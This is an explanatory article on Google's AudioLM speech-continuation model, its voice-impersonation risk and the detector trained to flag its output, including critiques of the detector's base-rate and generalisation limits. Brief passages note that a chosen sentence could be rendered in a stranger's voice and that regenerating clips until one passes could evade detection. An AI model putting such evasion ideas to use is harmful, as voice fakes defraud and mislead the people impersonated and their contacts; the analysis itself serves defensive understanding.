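# Google's AudioLM paper (2022): the risk of voice impersonation and the detector for its synthetic speech

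## How AudioLM continues a voice, and how Google handled synthetic voices before it

AudioLM is a model that generates audio by continuing a recording. Google Research described it in a September 2022 paper by Zalán Borsos and ten colleagues. Given three seconds of speech from a speaker who was not in its training data, AudioLM produces several more seconds in a closely matching voice, with the background noise and echo of the original recording. It can also continue piano music. The researchers warned that people could misuse the model for impersonation, and they trained a classifier that distinguished its speech from real speech with 98.6% accuracy.

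A stranger could get three seconds of almost anybody's voice, since most voicemail greetings are longer than that. Text-to-speech systems with many voices had usually needed tens of minutes of recordings per speaker, according to Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. That paper, also from Google, had already cut this to about five seconds, so using a short sample was not new in 2022. The model in *AudioLM*, by Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), learned from 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts. From a short sample, it reproduced the surroundings of the recording along with the voice. GSLM, an earlier audio-only model with a similar approach, could speak in only one voice, in clean recording conditions.

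### Turning sound into tokens

A text language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. AudioLM does the same with sound, but audio sequences are long. Its recordings hold 16,000 numbers per second, so a ten-second clip contains 160,000. The Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares every position in a sequence with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. AudioLM therefore works on tokens, each of which stands for a short stretch of sound. A token is a whole number that points to one entry in a fixed list of 1,024.

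Some of these tokens come from a neural codec, a trained network that compresses audio into discrete codes and rebuilds the sound from them. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) describes the codec that AudioLM uses. In AudioLM's configuration, the encoder summarises each 20-millisecond frame of sound as a vector, a list of numbers. A quantiser replaces that vector with entries from learned lists called codebooks, and a decoder turns the entries back into sound. Using a single codebook would be impractical because at 80 bits per frame, the example in *SoundStream*, it would need $2^{80}$ entries.

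SoundStream uses a chain of small codebooks instead. The quantiser picks the entry in the first codebook that best matches the vector, subtracts it, and approximates the remainder with an entry from the next codebook, repeating this through the last one. The sum of the chosen entries approximates the original vector, much as 7.38 can be built up as 7, then 0.4, then −0.02. Because each code corrects the error left by the earlier ones, the early codes capture the broad character of the sound and the later ones add fine detail. AudioLM's version has 12 codebooks, so each frame gets 12 codes, called acoustic tokens, and there are 50 frames per second. Borsos and colleagues call the first four codes of each frame coarse and the other eight fine.

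The semantic tokens come from w2v-BERT, a network trained to fill in hidden stretches of speech. The researchers took the vectors from one of its middle layers, 25 per second, sorted them into 1,024 clusters, and used each vector's cluster number as the token. The name "semantic" is slightly misleading, because a single token mostly represents which speech sound is occurring. Words and grammar emerge from the order of many tokens.

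AudioLM needs both types of token because the semantic ones rebuild audio poorly and the acoustic ones more often confuse similar speech sounds. The researchers measured how often each type confused near-identical sounds, such as those in "bit" and "bet". With a single speaker, the error rate was 6.7% for semantic tokens and 22.4% for acoustic tokens at four codes per frame. On ViSQOL, an automatic score of how close rebuilt speech comes to the original, the acoustic tokens reached 3.3 and the semantic tokens 1.1. A model trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the speaker and recording conditions of the prompt, but its speech was often close to babbling.

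### Three stages, with the numbers filled in

AudioLM chains three Transformers of about 300 million parameters each. In their speech tests, the researchers gave it a 3-second prompt (the recording to continue), and it generated a 7-second continuation.

The semantic stage determines what comes next in the speech. The prompt becomes 3 × 25 = 75 semantic tokens. The stage then predicts 7 × 25 = 175 more, one at a time, appending each to the sequence before predicting the next. Formally, it models $p(z_t \mid z_{<t})$, the probability of each semantic token $z_t$ given all the earlier ones. It does not use the acoustic tokens, on the assumption that, given the semantic tokens so far, the next one does not depend on how the speaker or the room sounds.

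The coarse acoustic stage then adds a voice to the sentence. Its input is all 250 semantic tokens, covering the prompt and the continuation, plus the prompt's 3 × 50 × 4 = 600 coarse acoustic tokens. It generates 7 × 50 × 4 = 1,400 new coarse tokens. If $y_t^q$ is the $q$-th code of frame $t$, the stage models $p(y_t^q \mid z, y_{<t}^{\le 4}, y_t^{<q})$, so each code depends on the whole semantic sequence $z$, the coarse codes of all earlier frames, and the codes already chosen for the current frame.

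The fine acoustic stage adds 7 × 50 × 8 = 2,800 fine tokens, which remove compression artefacts left by the coarse codes. It does not use the semantic tokens, on the assumption that the coarse codes already contain whatever the fine ones depend on, and it processes the audio in separate three-second chunks. SoundStream's decoder then converts the codes into a waveform.

The seven new seconds thus take 4,375 tokens, where the raw waveform would take 112,000 numbers. Splitting the work into stages keeps each sequence short. The longest in this example is the coarse stage's, at 250 + 2,000 = 2,250 tokens. The actual semantic counts are lower than 75 and 175, because a held sound can yield the same token several times in a row and the researchers removed these repeats in the semantic and coarse stages. Each stage samples at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt leads to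 different continuations on different runs.

### Which tokens carry the voice

To test whether the continuations kept the speaker's voice, Borsos and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise 291 people from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The network was almost perfect on real recordings held back from its training and scored 100% on recordings compressed and reconstructed with SoundStream, so compression alone does not make a speaker unrecognisable to it.

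The researchers then generated three 7-second continuations for each 3-second prompt and ran the network on the continuations without the prompts. It identified the prompt's speaker in 92.6% of cases. For comparison, they kept the semantic tokens of real clips but had the two acoustic stages generate new acoustic tokens. The network identified the original speaker in only 3.2% of these clips. Random guessing would be right 1 time in 291, or about 0.3%.

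A speech recogniser got 2.5% of words wrong on the original clips and 6.0% on the versions regenerated from semantic tokens alone. The semantic tokens therefore preserve most of the words, but they carry little information about the speaker. When the researchers regenerated speech repeatedly from the same semantic tokens, the speakers and recording conditions varied widely. Unlike the regenerated clips, the continuations also used acoustic tokens from the person's own recording, so the voice must come from those tokens.

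"Almost open" is the right strength for this claim, since 3.2% is still roughly nine times the guessing rate. The researchers heard only slight variation in rhythm and intonation between clips made from the same semantic tokens. Those tokens therefore seem to carry most of a person's manner of speaking, which may explain why the result is above chance, while the acoustic tokens carry the timbre. The network had to choose among 291 people, so the 92.6% figure measures how often a continuation sounded more like the right speaker than like the other 290. A bank's voice-identification system is a harder test because it can reject everyone.

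### Continuing a voice without choosing its words

AudioLM takes a recording as its prompt and accepts no text. Its semantic stage determines the words that follow, which are usually grammatical and fit the prompt, but the user can't choose them. A fraudster who wanted a particular person's voice to ask for a money transfer could only keep rerunning the model in the hope that it produced the request. Speech continuation therefore differs from voice cloning, which produces chosen words in a particular person's voice. The difference matters less for an attack on a voice-identification system that accepts any sentence in the right voice.

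It was also a weak barrier. The coarse acoustic stage works on whatever semantic tokens it receives, and in the comparison above they came from a real recording, not the semantic stage. In principle, someone could combine the semantic tokens of a chosen sentence with the acoustic tokens of a stranger's prompt to produce that sentence in the stranger's voice. The 2022 paper reports no such experiment. But Borsos and Zeghidour (2022), in *AudioLM*, a post on Google's research blog, named text-to-speech as a future extension. Google researchers added text control the next year with SPEAR-TTS.

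### Google's practice before AudioLM

Google had been able to turn typed text into speech in a stranger's voice since 2018, and its AI Principles, published on 7 June that year, already applied to this technology. The principles followed months of internal protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees had signed a petition against the contract and dozens had resigned. In the principles, Google promised to limit harmful or abusive applications of its technology. Before making a technology available, it would consider its likely use, how easily people could adapt it for harm, whether it was unique, and the scale of its effects. The principles have no rule about synthetic voices, so research teams had to work out for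 themselves what the document required.

In the 2018 text-to-speech paper, one network turns a few seconds of someone's speech into a vector that describes the voice, and a second network reads any typed sentence aloud in a voice that fits the vector. The likeness was moderate. On a five-point scale, listeners rated the similarity of clones of speakers the system had not been trained on at 3.28 and 3.03 on two datasets, compared with 4.67 and 4.33 for pairs of real recordings of one person. Jia and colleagues named the danger of "impersonating someone's voice without their consent", cited the AI Principles, and wrote that they had checked that their synthetic voices were easy to tell from real ones.

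Their check used a speaker-verification system, software that decides whether a recording matches a voice on file. They put ten real voices and a synthetic copy of each on file, and the system sorted new clips among the 20 with an equal error rate of 2.86%. (The equal error rate is the error at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.) Having the synthetic voices on file made the fakes easier to detect, but a bank would have only its customer's real voice. When the paper tested the system with only real voices on file, it usually matched speech from the better version of the synthesiser to the person being copied, with equal error rates of 5% to 6%. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the conclusion that the clones could not be confused with a real speaker.

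Google then helped others build detectors. In *Advancing research on fake audio detection*, Stanton (2019) announced that the company was giving thousands of synthetic phrases, in 68 voices, to participants in ASVspoof 2019, an open competition to detect fake speech. Stanton warned that synthetic speech could fool voice-authentication systems, be used to forge recordings of public figures, and lead people to dismiss authentic recordings as fake. According to Axios' *Defending against audio deepfakes before it's too late*, 49 teams entered detectors, and the best one was wrong 0.22% of the time.

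Within two years, the competition's database gave a less reassuring picture of Google's technology than the 2018 results had. In *ASV spoof 2019*, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), several of them Google employees, included a system built on the 2018 design, with a different network to generate the final waveform. Listeners rated its speech about as similar to the target speaker as real recordings were (the difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.81). Two baseline detectors had equal error rates of 15% and 19% on it. A speaker-verification system with no detector had an equal error rate of 58%, which means that the fakes tended to score higher than the genuine speaker. These clones had an advantage over the 2018 ones, because the builders had 200 recordings of each target to train on.

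Wang and colleagues also included in the database a version of this system that differed only in using an older signal-processing method to produce the waveform. The same two detectors had error rates of about 0.1% on that version. Changing only the last step of synthesis was enough to make trivially detectable speech hard to detect, so a detector's score on one generator is weak evidence of its score on another.

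By 2021 some Google researchers were building restrictions into the models themselves. Translatotron, a 2019 system that translates speech directly into speech in another language, could deliver the translation in anyone's voice, given a clip of that person. Jia, Ramanovich and colleagues (2021) removed this option in *Translatotron 2* because they saw it as a concern for production use. They used a voice-cloning system only to prepare the training data, in which each translation had the voice of the original speaker. The finished model has no input for a second voice, so it can only preserve the voice of the person it is translating. AudioLM has no comparable restriction, so whoever supplies the prompt chooses the voice.

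Google Cloud sold a service called Custom Voice, which built a synthetic voice for a business from recordings of an actor. Google reviewed each proposed use against its AI Principles and checked that the actor had consented. To prove that the recordings came from the person who had consented, the customer also had to submit a recording of the actor reading a sentence that Google chose, such as one agreeing to the creation of the synthetic voice.

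## The 2022 risk statement, the listening test and the detector

AudioLM has no consent check like the one in Custom Voice. Its researchers responded to the danger of misuse with a warning and a detector. The warning is in the paper's broader-impact statement, a section on the work's possible benefits and harms to society. This statement, Section VI, is a single paragraph of seven sentences.

### The warning

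The researchers say AudioLM could help people with speech impediments and assist in composing music. They also say that because AudioLM is a language model, the concerns about text models also apply to it, such as the risk of reflecting social biases in the training data. For details they refer readers to the paper on PaLM, a large text model that Google had described earlier in 2022.

A continuation may also fail to match the accent or dialect of the prompt if the speaker belongs to a group with few recordings in the training data. The researchers report no measurement of this, and their speaker-recognition test gave only one average for all the audiobook readers. If the problem is real, AudioLM would serve these speakers worse, but it would also be worse at impersonating them.

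The AudioLM researchers discuss deliberate misuse in one sentence. They write that because the model preserves a speaker's identity and manner of speaking, someone could use it to fool a voice-identification system or impersonate a particular person. For the first risk, they cite *ASVspoof 2021* by Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021), the plan for a later round of the detection competition to which Google had supplied fake speech in 2019. The plan defines a spoofing attack as an attempt to deceive a speaker-verification system by impersonating a user whose voice is on file. The researchers did not test AudioLM against such a system.

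Borsos and colleagues call it "of paramount importance" to design safeguards against misuse, and they present the detector as an important step. Section VI does not address who should have access to AudioLM, whether Google would publish the trained model, or who would run the detector. Borsos and colleagues addressed access in a blog post the following month.

### The listening test

A detector matters most if people can't tell synthetic speech from real speech by ear. To test whether they can, the researchers played 100 ten-second clips, all based on LibriSpeech audiobook readings, to 10 raters screened for English proficiency. Half the clips were original recordings passed through SoundStream. The other half began with three seconds of a real recording and continued with seven seconds from AudioLM. The raters knew that the first three seconds were always real, and had to decide whether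 the rest was original or synthetic. Nonsensical wording, a change of voice or room, or an audible glitch could reveal a synthetic continuation.

The raters were right in 51.2% of 1,000 ratings, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two (p = 0.23). That p-value matches a one-sided test, which asks only whether the raters did better than guessing; a two-sided test would give about 0.47. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 54%:

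$$0.512 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.512 \times 0.488}{1000}} \approx 0.512 \pm 0.031$$

The data are therefore compatible with a slight ability to hear the difference, but not with a large one.

This calculation treats the 1,000 ratings as independent, which they are not. The same 10 people produced all of them, so one rater with a good ear affects about 100 ratings, and several raters can spot the same clumsy continuation. The true interval is probably wider. For example, if each rater's answers had a correlation of just 0.02, the ratings would provide as much information as about 336 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 46% to 57%.

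The single percentage also doesn't show what kind of mistakes the raters made. A rater who answered "original" every time would score 50%, the same as one who guessed. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), a much larger study, gives separate figures for real and fake clips, based on 35,532 judgments by 1,768 people.

No rater had to recognise a person they knew. This limits what the test can show about impersonation, because the victim may be a parent or colleague of the person being copied. Someone who has known a speaker for years may notice unfamiliar habits of speech that a stranger would miss. But the raters were listening for fakes, and people answering the phone usually aren't. The test is good evidence that AudioLM's short continuations pass for real audiobook speech among strangers, but much weaker evidence about whether they would fool a relative.

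### How the detector works

The researchers reused the design of the network that had recognised 291 speakers for the detector. They trained the detector to classify speech as either an original recording or an AudioLM continuation.

The software first turns the sound into a log-mel spectrogram, a grid that shows how loud each range of frequencies is at each moment. It takes a 25-millisecond window of sound, measures the energy in 64 frequency bands, moves forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, roughly in line with human hearing. Taking logarithms compresses the gap between loud and quiet sounds. One second of audio becomes a grid of 64 rows and about 100 columns.

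The grid then goes through six convolution blocks. A convolution slides a small filter across the grid and records how strongly each spot matches the filter's pattern. Each block has filters that span three steps in time and filters that span three steps in frequency. Each channel records the matches for one learned pattern, and the number of channels grows from 64 in the first block to 512 in the last two. At each increase, the network halves the resolution in time and frequency, so later blocks respond to patterns that cover more time and a wider range of frequencies.

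The network is trained on one-second crops. It classifies a longer clip by combining its predictions for overlapping one-second windows that start every 250 milliseconds. A seven-second continuation has 25 such windows, so a single odd-sounding second need not decide the result.

The researchers trained the detector on original clips from a 100-hour portion of LibriSpeech and on AudioLM's continuations of three-second prompts from the same portion. They removed the prompts from the synthetic clips because the prompts were real speech. On an evaluation set with equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, where guessing would score 50%, the detector was right 98.6% of the time. The researchers do not report the size of this set, or how many of the errors were synthetic clips that the detector missed and how many were real recordings that it labelled synthetic.

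### Why the real clips went through SoundStream

SoundStream's decoder produces all of AudioLM's audio and leaves traces in it. If the real clips lack these traces, a network can tell real clips from generated ones by detecting the traces alone. When the real clips were uncompressed recordings, accuracy quickly reached 100%, and the researchers called the task trivial.

The researchers therefore passed the real clips through SoundStream as well. Both groups then had codec traces, so the detector could tell them apart only by flaws in the speech that AudioLM's language models had generated. This makes the 98.6% result more informative than the 100% result.

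A detector that recognised only the SoundStream codec would also have flagged genuine recordings. On 30 September 2022, Google released *Lyra V2*, a new version of its open-source speech codec. It uses SoundStream, according to Phoronix's *Google Announces Lyra V2 Low Bit-Rate Voice Codec*. A genuine voice message compressed with Lyra V2 could therefore carry much the same traces as AudioLM's output.

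Many later detectors have this weakness. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, argue that most of them rely mostly on traces of the last step, which builds the waveform, and little on the speech itself. They ran recent detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 test data after passing only the real clips through neural codecs. Performance dropped significantly with every codec except one. An attacker could therefore discredit a genuine recording by running it through a codec. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) attributes a similar problem to training data in which codec-processed speech is labeled fake.

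Cuccovillo and colleagues recommend making it standard practice to pass real training clips through the same codecs as the fakes while still labelling them natural. The AudioLM researchers had done this in 2022.

The paper doesn't report how the final detector performs on ordinary, uncompressed speech. The real clips in the 98.6% comparison had all been through SoundStream, unlike most recordings. Neural networks can be unreliable on material unlike their training data, so the detector might misclassify ordinary recordings, although they ought to look even less like AudioLM's output.

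### What 98.6% would mean if fakes were rare

On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the share of synthetic clips that the detector catches and the share of real clips that it passes. An accuracy of 98.6% means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 2.8%, so the example below assumes that each is 1.4%.

Suppose the detector screens 100,000 clips, of which 100 are synthetic. It catches 98.6% of those, or about 99. It also flags 1.4% of the 99,900 real clips, which makes about 1,399 false alarms. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of alarms that are right. If $\pi$ is the share of clips that are synthetic, TPR the share of synthetic clips caught and FPR the false-alarm rate, then

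$$\text{share right} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.986}{0.001 \times 0.986 + 0.999 \times 0.014} \approx 6.6\%.$$

More than 93% of the alarms would be about real recordings. With the same error rates, the result depends heavily on how common the fakes are:

| Synthetic clips per 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
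|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,300 | 700 | 98.6% |
| 5,000 | 4,930 | 1,330 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 986 | 1,386 | 42% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,399 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,400 | 0.7% |

The equal split of errors is a guess, and the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on it. A detector that missed 2.7% of fakes and flagged only 0.1% of real clips would also be 98.6% accurate on a balanced set. With 100 fakes in 100,000 clips, about half of its alarms would be correct. If all the errors were false alarms, that share would fall to about 3.5%. An operator could also require a higher score before raising an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but miss more fakes. The researchers published no results for stricter settings, so we can't tell how well this would work.

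Estimates of how common fakes are vary widely with the setting. In their plan for testing voice-identification systems, Delgado and colleagues assume that 5% of attempts are attacks, which corresponds to the 79% row. For video, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggests there may be fewer than one deepfake per million real videos. At one in a million, a detector with AudioLM's assumed error rates would raise about 14,000 false alarms for every fake it caught.

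A detector can be useful even when few of its alarms are correct, because the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of calling a customer back before a large transfer, where extra false alarms may be worth accepting. Checking only high-value requests can also raise the share of fakes among the clips tested. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) similarly recommends using detectors to trigger a second check rather than as the sole basis for allowing or blocking a payment.

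### Conditions outside the test

The 98.6% figure covers AudioLM's own continuations of audiobook readings. The researchers did not test the detector on speech from other generators, although Google later applied it to some of AudioLM's successors. They also did not test it on phone calls, clips with added noise, synthetic speech re-recorded from a loudspeaker, or fakes altered to avoid detection. The competition plan they cited for the voice-identification risk already covered several of these conditions, including calls over telephone and internet lines and recordings replayed in real rooms, as well as compressed audio.

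The results of that competition suggest that such conditions affect detection. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports on 33 detectors of compressed fake speech. The best had an equal error rate below 1% on the preliminary data. On the final data, which included unfamiliar compression methods and source recordings, every detector had an error rate above 15%.

Much of the difficulty came from the real speech. The winning detector's error rate was 0.55% when the real clips came from the same database as its training data, but 23.39% when they came from one of the new sources and the fakes stayed the same. AudioLM's detector was trained on real speech from a single collection of audiobook readings, so its false-alarm rate on voicemail or online video could be far above 1.4%, which would make the base-rate problem worse.

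In another part of the competition, Liu and colleagues found that detectors also did worse on narrowband phone audio, which suggests that high frequencies hold useful clues. AudioLM produces frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but a traditional phone line removes those above about 4,000.

Someone with access to both AudioLM and the detector could evade detection simply by generating clips until one passed, since the model's continuations differ from run to run. At a miss rate of 1.4%, this would take about 71 attempts on average if the attempts were independent. Publishing a detector would let anyone check a suspicious recording, but it would also let attackers test their fakes.

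Google does not appear to have released the detector. Borsos and colleagues repeated its accuracy in their blog post but did not offer a download. The paper describes the network in enough detail for others to build a similar one, and LibriSpeech is public, but the synthetic half of the training data had to come from AudioLM. To test other detectors on AudioLM speech, Xie, Xiong and colleagues collected 48 synthetic clips from Google's demonstration page for their 2024 paper, *Does Current Deepfake Audio Detection Model Effectively Detect ALM-based Deepfake Audio?*

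The generator was easier to imitate than the detector. SourcePulse's *audiolm-pytorch* describes an outside programmer's open-source version of AudioLM, with a text-to-speech extension. Nobody has shown that Google's detector would detect speech from a model trained with that code.

ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, released a classifier that lets the public check whether a clip came from its own models. The company said the classifier was over 99% accurate on unmodified audio and over 90% accurate on clips that had been through a codec or had added reverberation, and that accuracy fell further after heavier editing.

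## Google withholds AudioLM and reuses its detector, October 2022 to 2023

In a Google research blog post on 6 October 2022, a month after the paper, Borsos and colleagues wrote that AudioLM was for research purposes and that they had "no plans to release it more broadly at this time". They called the detector a first step against misuse and said future work might explore watermarking, which puts an inaudible signal into generated audio.

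In the post, the researchers described the danger more mildly than in the paper. They left out impersonation and attacks on voice-identification systems, and wrote that they had built the detector because people might mistake AudioLM's short samples for real speech.

### Why Google kept the model back

In the post, Borsos and colleagues discuss the risks in the paper next to the decision to withhold AudioLM, but they do not write that the risks led to the decision. Sungwon Kim and colleagues did make that link for a system they built in 2022, which could imitate a speaker from ten seconds of speech. They wrote that "given this potential misuse" they had decided not to release their code (quoted in Barnett, 2023, *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*).

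Google was also withholding models unrelated to voice. In May 2022 its researchers described Imagen, which generates pictures from text, and declined to release the code or a public demo. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups in the United States try LaMDA, a conversational model it had announced in 2021, through a few restricted demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google would therefore probably have withheld AudioLM even if the paper had contained no warning.

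Misuse is still relevant, because the Imagen researchers gave it as a reason for their own decision. Google had also just released the SoundStream codec in Lyra V2, but a codec only reproduces speech it is given, whereas AudioLM produces speech that the person never uttered. Releasing the codec and withholding AudioLM is consistent with concern about misuse, but also with giving away components and keeping the most valuable models. Most likely, Google withheld AudioLM out of a general caution in which misuse was one consideration. There is no evidence that the risk statement itself changed the decision.

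### Chosen words in a stranger's voice

In early 2023, Kharitonov, Vincent and colleagues at Google presented SPEAR-TTS in *Speak, Read and Prompt*. This successor to AudioLM reads typed text aloud in the voice of a three-second sample. It replaces AudioLM's semantic stage with a network that translates text into semantic tokens. A second network turns these into acoustic tokens and takes the voice from the sample, much as AudioLM's coarse stage does.

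The system needed only 15 minutes of transcribed speech, from a single speaker. The researchers used it to train a network that turns semantic tokens back into text. They transcribed 551 hours of other recordings with that network, then trained the text-to-token network on the results. The system's second network needed no transcripts, so it could learn from 60,000 hours of audiobooks with thousands of voices.

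Adding text control barely reduced the likeness to the speaker's voice. The network that had recognised 291 speakers for the AudioLM paper identified the right person in 92.4% of SPEAR-TTS clips, compared with 92.6% of AudioLM's continuations. Kharitonov and colleagues repeated the warning about impersonation and voice identification, and tested whether the AudioLM detector would recognise the new system's speech.

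The SPEAR-TTS researchers took recordings from a part of LibriSpeech that the detector had not been trained on and made two clips from each. For one, they had SPEAR-TTS synthesize the sentence. For the other, they converted the real recording into acoustic tokens and back into sound, for the same reason that the AudioLM researchers had passed their real clips through SoundStream. The detector classified 82.5% of this balanced set correctly.

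Kharitonov and colleagues overstated the classifier's accuracy when they wrote that it could "reliably" detect SPEAR-TTS speech. The error rate had risen from 1.4% to 17.5%, and chance is unlikely to explain the rise if they used most of the roughly 2,700 recordings in this part of LibriSpeech. They did not publish how the errors split between false alarms and missed fakes. If the split was even and 100 clips in 100,000 were synthetic, fewer than 1 alarm in 200 would be correct. If the false-alarm rate had instead stayed at 1.4%, the detector would have missed about a third of the fakes.

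Google's researchers expected better results from a detector trained directly on SPEAR-TTS speech. This is plausible, but such training requires many clips from the generator being detected. Google had these for its own models, but a bank would not have them for a system that a fraudster had built or modified privately.

### Why SoundStorm was easier to detect

Later in 2023 the same detector did far better on another Google model. *SoundStorm* (Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues, 2023) described a faster replacement for AudioLM's two acoustic stages and reported a detection figure of 98.5%.

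AudioLM predicts acoustic tokens one at a time. SoundStorm starts with all of them hidden and fills in many at once, working from the coarsest code of each frame to the finest. It makes 16 passes over the first code and one over each of the other 11, for a total of 27. Thirty seconds of speech contain 18,000 acoustic tokens, which SoundStorm produces in half a second on one of Google's specialised AI chips.

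The SoundStorm paper does not describe the test set or make clear whether 98.5% was the accuracy on a balanced set or the share of synthetic clips that the detector caught. If it was the share caught, it does not measure false alarms.

| Generator | Acoustic codes per frame | Semantic token list | Real clips in the detection test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLM | 12 | 1,024 | Passed through SoundStream | 98.6% |
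| SPEAR-TTS | 3 | 512 | Passed through acoustic tokens | 82.5% |
| SoundStorm | 12 | 1,024 | Not described | 98.5% |

The codec settings may explain these results. SoundStorm used 12 codes per frame, as AudioLM did, while SPEAR-TTS used three. Real speech rebuilt from three codes loses more detail, and the detector may have mistaken some of it for synthetic speech. The way a model predicts its acoustic tokens doesn't explain the results, since SPEAR-TTS predicts them one at a time, like AudioLM, yet was harder to detect than SoundStorm, which works quite differently.

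Another possible cause is that SPEAR-TTS generated three versions of each sentence and kept the one with the highest automatic quality rating. This may have discarded the clips with the flaws that the detector had learned to recognise. Google's researchers did not test these explanations separately.

The detector lost a third of its advantage over guessing when tested on SPEAR-TTS, a closely related system that came from many of the same researchers, was trained on the same audiobooks and used the same type of codec. A competitor's generator would probably differ more from AudioLM, and Google published no result for one. The detector's accuracy on AudioLM's speech was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on other systems, even Google's.

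The SoundStorm paper argued from the detector's 98.5% result that SoundStorm was "unlikely to introduce additional risks" beyond those already discussed for AudioLM and SPEAR-TTS. That follows only if risk depends mainly on detectability. SoundStorm also imitated voices better than AudioLM's acoustic stages did. Its speech averaged 0.57 to 0.59 in similarity to the voice in the prompt, as measured by a speaker-verification network, where 1 is a perfect match. Speech from AudioLM's acoustic stages averaged 0.46 to 0.48.

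The researchers reported that SoundStorm was also about a hundred times faster than the stages it replaced, which implies that those stages took roughly 50 seconds to produce a 30-second clip, too slow for a live telephone call. Combined with a text-to-token network like the one in SPEAR-TTS, SoundStorm could turn a script and a short sample of two voices into a 30-second dialogue in two seconds. The researchers gave no separate detection result for this combination, although it comes closest to voice cloning.

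Both papers again named watermarking as future work. SoundStorm linked it to "any potential product usage", so by then the researchers were at least considering products. Google's watermark, SynthID, came later.

### MusicLM goes from withheld to public test

MusicLM shows how soon Google could drop its refusal to release a model. MusicLM applied AudioLM's approach to music and generated songs from written descriptions. When Google's researchers presented it in January 2023, they wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point" (quoted in Barnett).

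MusicLM's researchers were worried about risks involving music, and the passages that Barnett cites do not mention voice impersonation. MusicLM might reproduce songs from its training data, so the researchers studied how much it had memorised. They also raised the possible misappropriation of creative work and of the music of under-represented cultures. The statement about not releasing the model came directly after a call for more work on these risks, which makes the connection between the risks and the decision clearer than in the AudioLM post.

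The demonstration clips created demand. Fortune (2023) quoted Keunwoo Choi, a scientist at the audio company Gaudio Lab, who called MusicLM "bigger than ChatGPT to me", and an entrepreneur who was eager for it to go mainstream.

On 10 May 2023, less than four months after the MusicLM paper, Google opened MusicLM to people who signed up through AI Test Kitchen. Users typed a description, received two versions of a song and could mark the one they preferred. Google blocked some requests that named particular artists or asked for vocals, and it kept the trained model on its own servers. It does not appear to have run a similar test of AudioLM. Requests to AudioLM would have been harder to filter, because a three-second recording doesn't reveal whether the speaker has agreed to its use.

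### What other developers did

AudioLM's three-second prompt soon became common. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes speech synthesis from text and one very short voice sample as the most popular use case in the literature. An early example, Microsoft's VALL-E, appeared in January 2023. Its paper, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), cited AudioLM and warned in nearly the same words about "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker".

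They did less on safeguards, writing that a detector for VALL-E's speech could be built but reporting no attempt to build one. *VALL-E 2* (2024), Microsoft's paper on the model's successor, repeated that a detector was possible. It added that a version for real-world use should include a way to confirm that speakers approve the use of their voices.

VALL-E also provided evidence on how well these models handle accents, an issue the AudioLM researchers had raised but not measured. Listeners rated its likeness to the target speaker at 4.38 out of 5 on audiobook readings, close to the 4.5 for real recordings. On a collection with more varied accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and real recordings 4.29. Microsoft's researchers blamed the training data, a 60,000-hour collection of audiobooks. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* notes that VALL-E's demonstration clips fail to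 reproduce Scottish accents. AudioLM was trained on the same audiobooks, so it probably had a similar weakness.

Microsoft did not release VALL-E, which limited what outsiders could check. Kharitonov and colleagues had to use 24 clips from Microsoft's demonstration page to compare it with SPEAR-TTS. Meta's researchers left VALL-E out of the listening tests for their own speech generator in *Voicebox* (2023) because it was unavailable.

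The Voicebox researchers came closest to following up AudioLM's safety work, by training a detector modelled on the one in the SPEAR-TTS paper. The detector could easily tell Voicebox's speech from original recordings, but the task became much harder when the researchers first converted the real recordings into Voicebox's internal format and back. The AudioLM researchers had seen the same contrast with SoundStream, Google's codec. Voicebox builds its sound from spectrograms instead, so the problem is not limited to SoundStream. When Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023, it explicitly gave the potential for misuse as its reason for withholding the model and code.

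The outside programmer published the code for his version of AudioLM, but users still had to train the networks. In April 2023 the start-up Suno released a trained model, Bark, a text-to-audio generator whose design it compared to AudioLM and VALL-E. To make cloning harder, Suno restricted users to a set of synthetic voices it provided. It also published a classifier for Bark's output, which the public could test. Outsiders could not test Google's detector because Google had kept both it and AudioLM private.

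### A thin response to the safety work

Press coverage in 2022 mentioned the danger but did not examine the detector. Erdine (2022) warned in *AudioLM indiscernibly mimics speech and music* that people could tamper with recordings for political or legal purposes, and said that a computer can tell natural audio from artificial audio, although the result covered only AudioLM's own clips. The Decoder's *Google shows generative AI model for speech and music* quoted the paper's sentence on impersonation and described the detector more accurately, as a model that reliably recognises AudioLM's output. Neither article discussed false alarms or other generators. Xu, in *Google’s new AI can hear a snippet of song*, led with the quality of the sound and its possible use in music for videos.

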